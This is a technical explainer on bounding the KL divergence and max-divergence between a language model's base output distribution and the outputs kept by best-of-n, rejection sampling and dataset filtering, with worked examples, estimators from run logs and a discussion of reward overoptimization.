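# Bounding how far a selection procedure can move outputs from their base distribution

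## Selection from a base distribution and how its effect is measured

A generative AI model samples its answers at random, so sending the same prompt twice usually produces two different answers. Many systems draw several answers and keep one. Engineers do this to give users better replies, find a program that passes its tests, screen out unsafe text, or pick training examples for the next model. Names for this practice include best-of-n sampling, reranking and rejection sampling.

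Suppose a language model answers one prompt 16 times. A second model, called a reward model, scores each answer by predicting how much people would like it, and the system shows the user the answer with the highest score. Although the language model wrote that answer, over many repetitions the answers that reach users differ from its typical output, and we want to measure by how much.

The base distribution, q, is the distribution of the model's answers to this prompt before selection. Papers on language models usually call it the "reference policy". Each of the 16 draws is a candidate, and the number used to rank it is its score. The selection procedure is the whole rule that draws candidates and returns one of them. The selected distribution, P, is the distribution of the returned answer, averaged over the randomness in the draws and any randomness in the choice itself.

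### Density ratio, KL divergence and max-divergence

The density ratio of an answer, P(y)/q(y), is its probability after selection divided by its probability under the base distribution. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) uses a toy model with three possible answers. Suppose the system draws two candidates and keeps the better one. The worst answer has base probability 0.3 and is returned only if both draws produce it, so its probability after selection is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. The best answer has base probability 0.1 and is returned unless both draws miss it, so its probability becomes 1 − 0.9² = 0.19. The middle answer has the remaining probability, 0.72.

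| Answer | Base probability q | Selected probability P | Density ratio | Natural log of ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.3 | −1.204 |
| Middle | 0.60 | 0.72 | 1.2 | 0.182 |
| Best | 0.10 | 0.19 | 1.9 | 0.642 |

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, is the average of the last column, with the selected probabilities as weights:

KL(P‖q) = Σ P(y) ln[P(y)/q(y)] = 0.09 × (−1.204) + 0.72 × 0.182 + 0.19 × 0.642 ≈ 0.145.

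The max-divergence is the largest entry in that column, 0.642. The KL divergence is an average of the entries, so it can never exceed the max-divergence. With 16 candidates instead of two, the KL divergence rises to 1.49 and the max-divergence to 2.10.

These numbers are in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. Base-2 logarithms give bits, and one bit is about 0.693 nats, so a doubling of probability is one bit. The bit comes from coding theory, where the KL divergence is the extra length per message from compressing outputs of P with a code designed for q. Van Erven and Harremoës (2012), in *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence*, place both measures in one family, indexed by a number called the order. KL divergence has order 1, max-divergence has order infinity, and the value never falls as the order rises.

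Max-divergence and KL divergence can differ greatly when selection favors rare outputs. If selection raises an answer's probability from one in a million to one in a thousand, its density ratio is 1,000 and the max-divergence is at least 6.9 nats. The same answer adds about 0.007 nats to the KL divergence because it still rarely appears, so a small KL divergence mainly reflects typical outputs and doesn't rule out large changes in the probability of rare ones.

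### The direction, and why the number stays finite

KL divergence is not symmetric. In the table, KL(P‖q) is 0.145 nats, while KL(q‖P), which averages over the base model's answers, is 0.188. If the system instead redraws until it gets something other than the worst answer, that answer's selected probability is zero and KL(q‖P) is infinite, while KL(P‖q) is only 0.36 nats (the logarithm of one over the 0.7 chance of passing). For selection, KL(P‖q) is the useful direction because it measures how unusual the outputs that people receive would be if they came from the base model.

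Selection only returns outputs that the base model generated, so P(y) is zero wherever q(y) is zero, and the density ratio P(y)/q(y) is defined for every output that selection can return. This property is called absolute continuity. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) proves it for best-of-n and gives the density ratio explicitly. Absolute continuity guarantees that the KL divergence of P from q is finite when there are finitely many possible outputs, but not when there are infinitely many. For example, a Cauchy and a normal distribution both cover the whole number line, yet the KL divergence of the Cauchy from the normal is infinite because the Cauchy has far heavier tails. Selecting from a fixed number of candidates keeps the divergence finite even with infinitely many possible outputs, because it caps the density ratio. This guarantee does not apply if an editor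 adds a sentence that the base model could never write.

### Why nobody can just compute it

The usual way to estimate a KL divergence is to draw outputs y from P, compute ln P(y) − ln q(y) for each, and average the results. When q is a language model, the second term is easy to compute, because the model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time with a known probability, and q(y) is the product of those probabilities.

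P(y), the probability that the procedure outputs y, is not directly available. The procedure chose y over 15 particular alternatives, but it could also have chosen y over others, so P(y) is a sum over every possible batch that contains y. Each term is the probability of the batch times the chance that the procedure picks y from it. The sum has too many terms to compute directly, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives about 10^470 possible texts of 100 tokens, and even more possible batches. Rerunning the procedure and counting how often y returns doesn't work either, because a long text will in practice never recur.

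Best-of-n is the easiest case. Beirami and colleagues show that if no two outputs share a score, the sum simplifies to P(y) = F(y)ⁿ − F⁻(y)ⁿ, where F(y) is the base probability of scoring no higher than y and F⁻(y) is the base probability of scoring strictly lower. For the middle answer above, this gives 0.9² − 0.3² = 0.72. But computing F(y) requires adding up the probabilities of every output that scores no higher than y, and they describe estimating the divergence directly as intractable when there are many possible outputs. When a person picks whichever answer she likes, there is no formula for P(y).

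Some generators do not report q(y) either. A reasoning model writes a long thinking trace before its answer. *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (2025) describes the probability of the answer as a sum over every trace that might have preceded it, and *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening* (2026) notes that many distinct traces may lead to the same answer. The model gives only the probability of one particular trace followed by the answer, which is usually much smaller than this sum. Masked diffusion models, which start from blanked-out text and fill it in over many steps, have the same problem because the probability of the finished text is a sum over all the paths that could have produced it.

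### Two rules that get around this

By the chain rule, the KL divergence of an output produced in stages is the sum of the expected divergences of the stages, each conditioned on the earlier ones. Suppose a model picks method A or B with equal probability and gets the answer right half the time with either method. After selection, it picks A with probability 0.75 and is right 80% of the time with A, while its accuracy with B is unchanged. The first stage contributes 0.131 nats. The second contributes 0.193 nats when the method is A and nothing when it is B, for an average of 0.75 × 0.193 = 0.145 nats. The weight is 0.75 because the expectation is taken over the selected distribution. The total is 0.275 nats, which matches a direct calculation over the four combinations of method and correctness.

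The data-processing inequality states that applying the same operation to the outputs of P and q, such as translating them, grading them, or deleting half of each output, cannot increase the divergence between the two distributions. In the three-answer example, if a grader records only whether an answer was the best one, the probabilities are 0.19 against 0.10, and the divergence falls from 0.145 to 0.037 nats. If the grader records only whether it was the worst, the divergence falls to 0.130 nats.

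The second rule follows from the first, by an argument in the MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes *Information measures*. The grader treats outputs from both distributions the same way, so the output and its grade together have the same divergence as the output alone. Splitting the pair with the grade first shows that this total also equals the divergence of the grades plus a remainder that cannot be negative. The divergence of the grades therefore cannot exceed that of the outputs. Van Erven and Harremoës prove that max-divergence obeys this inequality too.

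For a reasoning model, a bound on the divergence for traces and answers together also bounds the divergence for the answers alone, because deleting the trace cannot increase the divergence. *Improving Discrete Diffusion Unmasking Policies Beyond Explicit Reference Policies* (2025) uses the same step for masked diffusion, where the divergence between whole paths is an upper bound on the divergence between finished texts.

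The inequality also gives lower bounds on the KL divergence. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) reduces each mathematical solution to "correct" or "incorrect" and compares the success rates of the base model and the selected outputs. If the base model is right 10% of the time and the selected outputs are right 90% of the time, the KL divergence is at least 1.76 nats, regardless of how the selection worked or what else it changed.

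### What the number is for

One use of the KL divergence is to measure selection pressure. A score is a proxy for what people want, and a system that optimizes the score hard enough will find outputs that score well but that people don't want. This is Goodhart's law. OpenAI's 2022 blog post *Measuring Goodhart's law* treats the KL divergence as the measure of "how much optimization we have done".

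*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example of how selection can favor a rare bad answer. A model gives two ordinary answers with probability 0.49 each and a third with probability 0.02. Their true acceptabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, but a flawed reward model scores them 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64, so the rare answer scores highest even though it is the least acceptable. Running best-of-n on these figures gives the following results.

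| Candidates drawn | KL divergence (nats) | Chance of the rare bad answer | Average true acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2% | 0.743 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 4% | 0.808 |
| 4 | 0.47 | 8% | 0.844 |
| 16 | 1.01 | 28% | 0.762 |
| 32 | 1.54 | 48% | 0.662 |

A little selection helps because the score ranks the two common answers correctly, but by 32 candidates the user would be better off with no selection.

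Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, looked for this pattern in real language models. They used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judgement, trained weaker proxies on its labels, and optimized against the proxies. The gold score first rose roughly with the square root of the KL divergence and then fell.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, explain the square root using a simplified model in which true rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If K is the KL divergence from the base, the gain in average true reward is at most K/t + tσ²/2 for every positive number t. Choosing the t that minimizes this expression gives a limit of σ√(2K). The average can therefore improve by at most one standard deviation at half a nat, two at 2 nats, and four at 8 nats, which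 is about the divergence from picking the best of 8,192 candidates. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) uses the same square-root limit. The limit depends on thin tails. If a few very rare outputs have enormous rewards, a tiny divergence can shift the average a long way.

Aouad and colleagues find a second ceiling, set by the training data. A proxy trained on M pairwise comparisons supports roughly log M nats of selection pressure, and going beyond that risks the decline shown in the table. A developer who wants to stay within this limit has to know how much pressure a procedure applies.

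KL divergence measures how far outputs move from the base distribution but not whether they improve, so two methods with the same divergence can give different results. OpenAI warned that "not all nats are equal": at small divergences, best-of-n improved results more per nat than reinforcement learning did, but reinforcement learning could reach 10 nats with little compute, while best-of-n would need around 60,000 candidates.

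The other use is to apply developers' extensive tests of the base model to the system they deploy, which includes selection. Beirami and colleagues argue that when the KL divergence is small, the selected outputs largely keep the base model's capabilities, and a risk team can show that the deployed system has not drifted far from a reference it already considers safe. The max-divergence supports a stricter claim because it limits how many times more likely any harmful output can become.

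Both uses need only an upper limit on the divergence, which can follow from the selection procedure even when nobody can compute P(y) for a single answer. If a system draws 16 candidates and returns one of them, the result cannot be arbitrarily far from the base, and establishing this doesn't require reading the answers or inspecting the scorer. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) draws on a related theorem of Block and Polyanskiy, which shows that any algorithm imitating a target distribution using only samples from a base needs a minimum number of samples, and that this number grows with the mismatch between the two distributions. A few samples can therefore reach only nearby distributions. The limit depends on the number of candidates, the rule for choosing among them and how often the system repeats the choice. For the best of 16, it is ln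 16 − 15/16, or 1.84 nats, for any prompt and reward model. The three-answer example is below this limit, at 1.49 nats.

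## Keeping only outputs that pass a test

Some outputs are either acceptable or not, with no ranking among them. A coding assistant can rerun a prompt until its program passes the unit tests, and a chatbot can redraw its answer until a safety filter lets one through. Statisticians call this rejection sampling, but the name is ambiguous because many papers use it for best-of-n, as *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out. Beirami and colleagues use the term "rewind-and-repeat" for drawing an output, testing it, and starting over after every failure.

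Let p be the acceptance probability, the chance that one draw from the base distribution passes. The procedure returns a particular passing output y on the first attempt with probability q(y). It returns y on the second attempt with probability (1 − p)q(y), because the first attempt has to fail, and on the third with probability (1 − p)²q(y). Adding up all the attempts gives

P(y) = q(y) × [1 + (1 − p) + (1 − p)² + …] = q(y)/p.

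Failing outputs have probability zero. The selected distribution is therefore the base distribution restricted to passing outputs, with every probability scaled up by the same factor. Since the density ratio is 1/p for everything the procedure can return, its average logarithm equals its largest logarithm:

KL(P‖q) = max-divergence = ln(1/p).

If a fraction p of the base model's outputs pass a test, keeping only those outputs produces a distribution whose KL divergence from the base is ln(1/p). That is 0.69 nats when half of all outputs pass, 2.30 when one in ten passes, and 6.91 when one in a thousand passes. The procedure needs 1/p draws on average to find a passing output, so every tenfold increase in average draws adds 2.3 nats. The formula is exact for any base model, provided that the draws are independent and the test always gives the same result for the same output.

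In the older and more general form of rejection sampling, acceptance is random. For example, the method in *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (2026) accepts each draw with a probability that depends on how strongly a target distribution favors it. If a(y) is the chance of accepting y, and p is now the overall acceptance rate, the density ratio is a(y)/p. This is at most 1/p, so ln(1/p) becomes an upper limit on the KL divergence. Suppose the base gives two answers equally often, and the system always accepts one and accepts the other half the time. The acceptance rate is 0.75 and the limit is 0.288 nats, but the KL divergence is only 0.057 nats.

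### Why no other passing distribution is closer

A system could also pass every time by memorizing one good answer and repeating it. Of all the distributions that always pass, rejection sampling produces the one closest to the base. To see this, let R be any distribution that returns only passing outputs. For each of these outputs, R(y)/q(y) is R(y)/P(y) times P(y)/q(y), and the last factor is always 1/p. Taking logarithms and averaging over R gives

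KL(R‖q) = KL(R‖P) + ln(1/p).

KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same. So R's KL divergence from the base distribution is at least ln(1/p), and only P attains that minimum. The same lower bound therefore holds for max-divergence. Kim, Thonet and colleagues (2024) give this proof in *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* and call P the "gold" distribution. They also point out that P preserves the relative odds of passing outputs. If the base model is 100 times as likely to write that potatoes were first cultivated in South America as in Africa, and both sentences pass, the ratio is still 100 after selection.

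Other ways of enforcing a rule do change these odds. For example, a developer could keep a word out of a text by blocking it at each step of generation instead of rejecting finished texts that contain it. Kim and colleagues use the example of "malaria". Blocking the word doesn't reduce the chance of starting a sentence about mosquitoes that would likely lead to it, while rejection makes such openings rarer.

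For example, suppose a model opens with mosquitoes half the time and then writes "malaria" in 90% of cases, while its other opening never leads to the word. Rejection sampling accepts outputs with probability p = 0.55, which gives a KL divergence from the base model of 0.60 nats. Blocking the word gives 1.15 nats, because it keeps the mosquito opening at 50% even though only 5% of the base model's texts open that way and avoid the word.

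Some evidence suggests that staying close to the base model matters when developers train on selected outputs. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a small network to tell even digits from odd ones, accepting any even digit as a label for an even image. They measured how much it had forgotten about classifying clothing. Among labelings that were always correct, the one closest to the base model caused the least forgetting, even less than reinforcement learning. KL divergence predicted forgetting well in this toy setting (R² of 0.96) and less well in language models (0.71). They averaged this divergence over the base model's outputs instead of the new model's, so their fitted curve for forgetting can't be applied directly to ln(1/p).

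Best-of-n may give more improvement per nat of divergence to a developer who only wants better scores on average and can tolerate some failures. Suppose the test is a score threshold that a fresh draw from the base passes with probability p. A selected output beats every fresh draw that fails and about half of those that pass, so Beirami and colleagues put its win rate against the base at 1 − p/2. With p = 0.16, the win rate is 92% and the divergence is 1.83 nats. The best of 16 wins up to 94% of the time for about the same divergence. But the threshold needs only about 6 draws on average, and raising it until it also needs 16 increases the win rate to 97% and the divergence to 2.77 nats.

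### Estimating the cost from run logs

Unlike best-of-n, unlimited retrying has no limit on how far it can move outputs from their base distribution, because the probability of passing, p, can be arbitrarily small. Someone therefore has to measure p, and an ordinary record of how many attempts each run took is enough to do so.

Beirami and colleagues prove that if a run took M attempts, the harmonic number H(M−1) = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(M−1) is an unbiased estimate of ln(1/p), meaning that its average over all possible runs equals ln(1/p). The sum includes the term 1/j exactly when the first j attempts all failed, which has probability (1 − p)^j. The average is therefore (1 − p) + (1 − p)²/2 + (1 − p)³/3 + …, which is the standard series for ln(1/p).

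| Attempts needed (M) | ln M | Estimated cost H(M−1), in nats |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 1.10 | 1.50 |
| 5 | 1.61 | 2.08 |
| 10 | 2.30 | 2.83 |
| 100 | 4.61 | 5.18 |

Although M averages 1/p, ln M underestimates ln(1/p) on average, by up to 0.577 nats when passes are rare. The harmonic number corrects for this.

A single run gives a noisy estimate. If p is 0.5, half of all runs pass on the first draw and give an estimate of zero, when the true value is 0.69 nats. *Unbiased and Efficient Log-Likelihood Estimation with Inverse Binomial Sampling* (van Opheusden, Acerbi and Ma, 2020) uses the same estimator to fit models of human behavior and shows that its variance never exceeds π²/6, however small p is. The standard deviation of a single estimate is therefore at most 1.28 nats, and averaging 100 runs reduces it to at most 0.13. The variance can be estimated from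 the same log by adding up 1/j² instead of 1/j.

These runs can use different prompts. A company that does one run on each of 10,000 prompts can average the 10,000 harmonic numbers to get an unbiased estimate of the average KL divergence from the base distribution, without knowing p for any prompt.

Drawing a fixed number of outputs and counting the passes works less well. If none of 100 draws passes, the observed pass rate is zero and the estimated divergence from the base distribution, −ln p, where p is the pass rate, is infinite. Van Opheusden and colleagues compare this to losing 100 bets on a slot machine, after which the gambler can't tell whether the chance of winning is 1% or 0.01%. Pass rates of 1% and 0.01% correspond to divergences of 4.6 and 9.2 nats. No formula based on a fixed number of draws can give an unbiased estimate of −ln p for every p.

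A developer who wants several passing answers to the same prompt may keep drawing until there are r of them. Mendo (2024), in *Estimating odds and log odds with guaranteed accuracy*, shows that if this takes N draws, H(N−1) − H(r−1) is an unbiased estimate of ln(1/p), with a variance below 1/(r − 1). Here p is the probability that a draw passes, and H(n) is the nth harmonic number. If 40 passes take 400 draws, the estimate is 2.31 nats with a standard error of at most 0.16.

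Real systems also stop retrying after a limited number of failures, so their logs are incomplete. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) tries each prompt up to five times, and reports both the average number of tries and how many prompts never passed. Leaving out the prompts that never passed would make the estimated shift from the base distribution too low. Even counting them as five failures adds at most H(5) = 2.28 nats each. For a prompt with p = 0.01, the estimate from such a log is 2.23 nats on average, less than half the true 4.61.

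### Retrying each prompt or filtering a pool

Developers who build training data usually start with thousands of prompts, some much harder than others. They can retry each prompt until it has a passing answer, which keeps the mix of prompts unchanged. Or they can draw the same number of answers for every prompt, pool them and delete the failures, which removes any prompt whose answers all fail.

Suppose answers pass with probability 0.9 on half the prompts and 0.01 on the other half. Retrying each prompt until an answer passes gives a KL divergence from the base distribution of 0.105 nats on an easy prompt and 4.605 on a hard one, for an average of 2.36. Filtering the pool is rejection sampling on pairs of prompt and answer, with an overall acceptance probability of 0.455, so the KL divergence is ln(1/0.455), or 0.79 nats.

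The chain rule splits this figure into a shift in the prompts and a shift in the answers. The table also includes an intermediate procedure that draws eight answers per prompt and keeps at most one that passes.

| | Retry every prompt | Eight draws, keep at most one | Filter the pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard prompts in the result | 50% | 7.2% | 1.1% |
| Divergence from the shift in prompts | 0 | 0.44 | 0.63 |
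| Divergence from the shift in answers | 2.36 | 0.43 | 0.15 |
| Total, in nats | 2.36 | 0.86 | 0.79 |
| Average draws per answer kept | 50.6 | 14.9 | 2.2 |

Filtering the pool never gives a larger divergence from the base than retrying does. By the minimality proof, the filtered pool is the closest distribution to the base among all distributions over passing pairs, and retrying produces one of those distributions. The lower divergence can mislead, though, because it comes mainly from discarding most of the hard prompts. A hard prompt's surviving answers are 4.61 nats from the base under all three procedures. Anyone who quotes a single divergence for a filtered dataset should say whether it includes the shift in prompts.

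This shift is large in practice. In *DART-Math*, Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2024) examined a widely used set of filtered solutions to competition problems. The hardest of the five difficulty levels had the most problems, but it supplied only 10.5% of the filtered solutions, and 51.1% of its problems had none. Their remedy, Uniform, samples solutions to each problem until it has 40 correct ones or reaches a cap on attempts. Models they trained on difficulty-balanced data clearly outperformed models trained on ordinary filtered data.

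Newer models still have this problem. In *Reasoning Reranking with Semantic IDs as the Sole Item Representation* (2026), a model ranked lists of items, giving eight responses per prompt, and a verifier kept the first response that put the right item on top. Only 1,940 of 6,000 prompts (32%) survived. The survival rate was 62% for lists of ten items and fell sharply for longer ones. *Dual-Phase LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives every problem 2 attempts, the unsolved ones 10 more, and those still unsolved another 100. This raises the chance that a problem with a 1% pass rate ends up in the data from 2% after the first two attempts to 68% after all of them.

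### When the retries run out

Someone building a dataset can drop a prompt after too many failures, but a chatbot has to reply with something. Its reply after the last failure can affect the divergence more than the test does. If the pass probability p is 0.1 and the system stops after five attempts, all five fail 59% of the time.

| After five failures, the system | KL divergence for this prompt (nats) |
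|---|---|
| Drops the prompt | 2.30 |
| Returns one more draw without testing it | 0.44 |
| Returns a message the base writes 1 time in 100 | 2.99 |
| Returns a message the base writes 1 time in a million | 8.42 |
| Returns a message the base never writes | infinite |

Dropping the prompt when no draw passes leaves the divergence at ln(1/p), because the number of failures before a pass doesn't affect which passing output is returned. *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* instead returns an extra draw from the base distribution. This keeps the divergence low but no longer guarantees that every output passes. With a pass/fail test, this method is equivalent to best-of-n with six draws.

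The divergence is hardest to bound when the procedure returns a fixed message after every attempt fails. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (2025), which combines several models, returns a special "abstain" symbol when it has accepted nothing after a set number of rounds. If the base model never produces the fallback, the density ratio divides by zero, and both the KL divergence and the max-divergence are infinite. More retries only make the fallback rarer. *End-to-End Efficient RL for Linear Bellman Complete MDPs with Deterministic Transitions* (2026) bounds the chance that K attempts all fail by e^(−pK), so with p = 0.1, about 140 attempts push it below one in a million. Both divergences are still infinite, because they are infinite whenever an output the base model never produces has any positive probability.

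Whether a message is impossible depends on how the model samples. A standard language model gives every token some probability, so a canned apology has a tiny but positive chance of appearing word for word, and the divergence is finite, though it may be huge. Many systems cut off unlikely tokens before sampling, which can make that chance exactly zero.

An infinite value here indicates very little about risk, since it comes only from a message that the developer wrote. It makes more sense to report how often the system falls back and the divergence of its other answers, which is still exactly ln(1/p). Also, with at most K attempts, no output y except the message can become more than K times likelier than under the base, because each attempt produces y with probability q(y). In the example, passing answers become 4.1 times likelier.

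### Training a model that passes more often

Retrying until an output passes is slow when the test is strict, and Kim and colleagues use ln(1/p), where p is the probability that an output passes, to speed it up. In one experiment, the language model Gemma-2B had to write 30 tokens containing the string "amazing". Only about one output in 435 did, so ln(1/p) was 6.07 nats. In another, a version of GPT-2 had to end a story that opened gloomily with a very positive sentence. It succeeded once in 200 attempts, which gives 5.30 nats.

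Their method, GUARD, first trains a new model to imitate the gold distribution P and then applies rejection sampling to the new model. Call the new model t, its acceptance probability p_t, and its filtered outputs P_t. The identity from the minimality proof, with t in place of the base, gives

KL(P‖t) = KL(P‖P_t) + ln(1/p_t).

The left side measures how badly the new model imitates P. The right side is the sum of the distortion that remains after filtering and the logarithm of the average number of draws. Neither term can be negative, so the left side is an upper limit on each, and better imitation lowers that limit. Training cannot always produce an exact match, because Kim and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no efficient model that writes token by token can match the distribution P exactly in some cases. The final filter ensures that every output passes the test.

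GUARD raised the acceptance probability from 0.0023 to 0.416 in the "amazing" task and from 0.005 to 0.306 in the story task, so two or three draws were usually enough. Asking for the word in the prompt also raised the pass rate, but it distorted the texts, making them less varied and clustering "amazing" near the beginning.

In the "amazing" task, GUARD's output distribution diverges from the newly trained model by ln(1/0.416), or 0.88 nats. Its divergence from the original Gemma is at least 6.07 nats, as it is for any method whose outputs always contain "amazing". Training does most of the search in advance, but a safety argument that relies on tests of the original model still has to use the larger number.

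Kim and colleagues also warn that the guarantee is only as reliable as the filter. Retrying multiplies the probability of every passing output by 1/p, including bad outputs that pass by mistake. With a filter as strict as the one for "amazing", a harmful text that passes becomes 435 times as likely as under the original model.

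## Best-of-n when no two candidates tie

If no two candidates ever have the same score, the KL divergence of best-of-n from the base distribution is exactly ln n − (n − 1)/n for any model, prompt or scorer.

### Deriving the formula

Each output has a quantile u, the share of the base model's outputs that score no higher than it does. An output with u = 0.9 scores at least as well as 90% of the base model's outputs. Without ties, the quantile of an output drawn from the base model is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so its probability density there is 1. This is true of any scorer, because quantiles depend on the scores only through their ranking.

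Best-of-n returns the candidate with the highest quantile. That quantile is below a value t only if all n candidates are below t, which has probability tⁿ. Differentiating gives the density of the winner's quantile, n·uⁿ⁻¹. Since the base density is 1, this is also the density ratio of an output at quantile u. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that ratio over winners:

KL(P‖q) = ∫ n·uⁿ⁻¹ ln(n·uⁿ⁻¹) du = ln n + (n − 1) ∫ n·uⁿ⁻¹ ln u du,

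with both integrals running from 0 to 1. Integration by parts turns the last integral into −∫ uⁿ⁻¹ du, which is −1/n. Therefore

KL(P‖q) = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

Without ties, each quantile belongs to a single output. The data-processing inequality therefore applies in both directions, so the divergence is the same whether we compute it on quantiles or on outputs.

| Candidates n | Max-divergence, ln n | KL divergence | Difference |
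|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.19 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 1.39 | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| 16 | 2.77 | 1.84 | 0.94 |
| 64 | 4.16 | 3.17 | 0.98 |
| 1000 | 6.91 | 5.91 | 1.00 |

The density ratio n·uⁿ⁻¹ is largest at the top of the ranking, where u = 1 and the ratio is n, so the max-divergence is exactly ln n. The KL divergence is lower because the winner usually falls slightly below u = 1. It typically lands near the quantile 1 − 1/n, where the density ratio is n(1 − 1/n)ⁿ⁻¹. For large n this ratio is close to n/e, and its logarithm is close to ln n − 1, one nat below the max-divergence.

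With 16 candidates, selection makes only the top 17% of the base model's outputs more likely, by a factor of up to 16. All other outputs become less likely, by a factor of about 2,000 for one in the middle of the ranking. Still, 5% of the time all 16 candidates fall in the bottom 83%, and the system returns an output that selection made less likely.

Doubling the number of candidates adds at most ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, to the KL divergence from the base distribution, which is why OpenAI estimated that reaching 10 nats would take around 60,000 candidates.

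### A second proof, and other divergences

Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models*, derives the same expression from the data-processing inequality. His proof also covers tied scores and continuous outputs.

The proof starts with an exponential random variable E, which exceeds x with probability e⁻ˣ. An increasing function T can turn E into a base score by matching quantiles, so that the median of E becomes the median score. Because T is increasing, the highest of n scores has the same distribution as T applied to the highest of n exponentials, a result Alfréd Rényi published in 1953. The same function T produces both the ordinary score and the winning score, so by the data-processing inequality, the divergence between the two scores is at most the divergence between E and the highest of n exponentials.

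The largest of n independent rate-1 exponential draws has density n(1 − e⁻ˣ)ⁿ⁻¹e⁻ˣ, and a single draw has density e⁻ˣ. Their ratio is n(1 − e⁻ˣ)ⁿ⁻¹, which is the earlier density ratio with u = 1 − e⁻ˣ, so the KL divergence is again ln n − (n − 1)/n.

The remaining step is to extend the bound from scores to outputs. Mroueh assumes that the same rule, which may be random, turns scores into outputs for both the base model and best-of-n. If several answers score 7, for instance, the rule could pick among them with the base model's relative odds. Such a rule exists whenever the system breaks ties regardless of the tied answers' content. The bound on outputs then follows from a second use of the data-processing inequality.

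The bound becomes an equality if neither step loses information. For this, Mroueh requires infinitely many possible outputs, each with its own score, and a continuous, strictly increasing cumulative distribution of scores. With finitely many outputs, T must map a range of exponential values to one score, so the formula is only an upper bound.

The argument uses only the data-processing inequality, so it holds for every divergence that satisfies that inequality. Mroueh derives the following bounds, which are exact under the same conditions. The last three columns list their values.

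| Measure | Limit for best-of-n | n = 2 | n = 16 | n = 1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL(P‖q) | ln n − (n − 1)/n | 0.19 | 1.84 | 5.91 |
| Reversed KL, KL(q‖P) | n − 1 − ln n | 0.31 | 12.2 | 992 |
| Chi-squared | (n − 1)²/(2n − 1) | 0.33 | 7.26 | 499 |
| Total variation | n^(−1/(n−1)) − n^(−n/(n−1)) | 0.25 | 0.78 | 0.99 |
| Hellinger | 2(√n − 1)²/(n + 1) | 0.11 | 1.06 | 1.87 |
| Rényi of order α (values for α = 2) | ln[n^α/(α(n − 1) + 1)]/(α − 1) | 0.29 | 2.11 | 6.22 |

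Reversed KL grows almost in proportion to n, because best-of-n makes most of the base model's outputs extremely rare. Chi-squared, the variance of the density ratio under the base distribution, grows at about half that rate.

Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. It limits how well anyone can tell them apart. If an answer is equally likely to come directly from the base model or from best-of-16, a judge who sees only that answer can guess its source correctly at most 89% of the time.

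For 16 candidates, the limit on the Rényi divergence rises from 1.84 at order 1 (the KL divergence) to 2.11 at order 2 and 2.77 at order infinity (the max-divergence).

### How the formula came into use

For several years researchers treated ln n − (n − 1)/n as the exact divergence of best-of-n from any language model. Mroueh finds this assumption in Stiennon and colleagues' 2020 paper *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, the 2021 WebGPT paper, Hilton and Gao's post *Measuring Goodhart's law*, and Gao and colleagues' study of overoptimization.

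The formula was convenient because these researchers wanted to plot scores against divergence. They had to estimate the divergence from samples for a model trained by reinforcement learning, but could calculate it from n for best-of-n.

Beirami and colleagues then showed that for a model with finitely many outputs, the formula gives an upper bound, and the true divergence can be far lower when a few outputs are very likely. Hilton and Gao's derivation had implicitly assumed that the same output almost never appears twice among the n candidates. The older plots are still usable because, if anything, they overstate the divergence of best-of-n, so its real trade-off is at least as good as they show.

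### Win rate at equal divergence

The win rate is the chance that a selected output scores higher than a fresh draw from the base model, with ties counting as half a win. An output at quantile u beats a fresh draw with probability u, so without ties the win rate of any procedure is the average quantile of its outputs.

For best-of-n this average is n/(n + 1). Beirami and colleagues explain it by symmetry. If we draw n + 1 outputs from the base model, give n to best-of-n and keep one as the opponent, each output is equally likely to be the best of the group, so the opponent wins one time in n + 1. They also prove that n/(n + 1) remains an upper limit when outputs can tie.

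Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, asked how high the win rate could go for a given KL divergence if a developer could use any distribution at all. The answer is to multiply the base probability of each output by e^(cu), where a larger constant c means stronger selection, and then rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1. Call the result P_c, and let Z = (e^c − 1)/c be the scaling constant. For any other distribution R,

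c × (win rate of R) − KL(R‖q) = ln Z − KL(R‖P_c).

The right side is largest when R equals P_c, so no distribution with the same divergence from the base as P_c can have a higher win rate.

The next table compares this optimum with best-of-n and with rejection sampling on a score threshold. In each row, all three have the same KL divergence from the base.

| n | KL divergence | Rejection sampling | Best-of-n | Highest possible |
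|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 58.8% | 66.7% | 67.6% |
| 4 | 0.64 | 73.5% | 80.0% | 80.4% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 92.0% | 94.1% | 94.1% |
| 64 | 3.17 | 97.9% | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Gui and colleagues find that best-of-n is always less than one percentage point below the optimum, with the largest gap at n = 2. The two distributions are similar because best-of-n weights outputs by uⁿ⁻¹, which equals e^((n−1) ln u). Near the top of the ranking, ln u is almost equal to u − 1, so this weight is nearly exponential in u, as the optimal weight is. With many candidates, almost all winners come from near the top.

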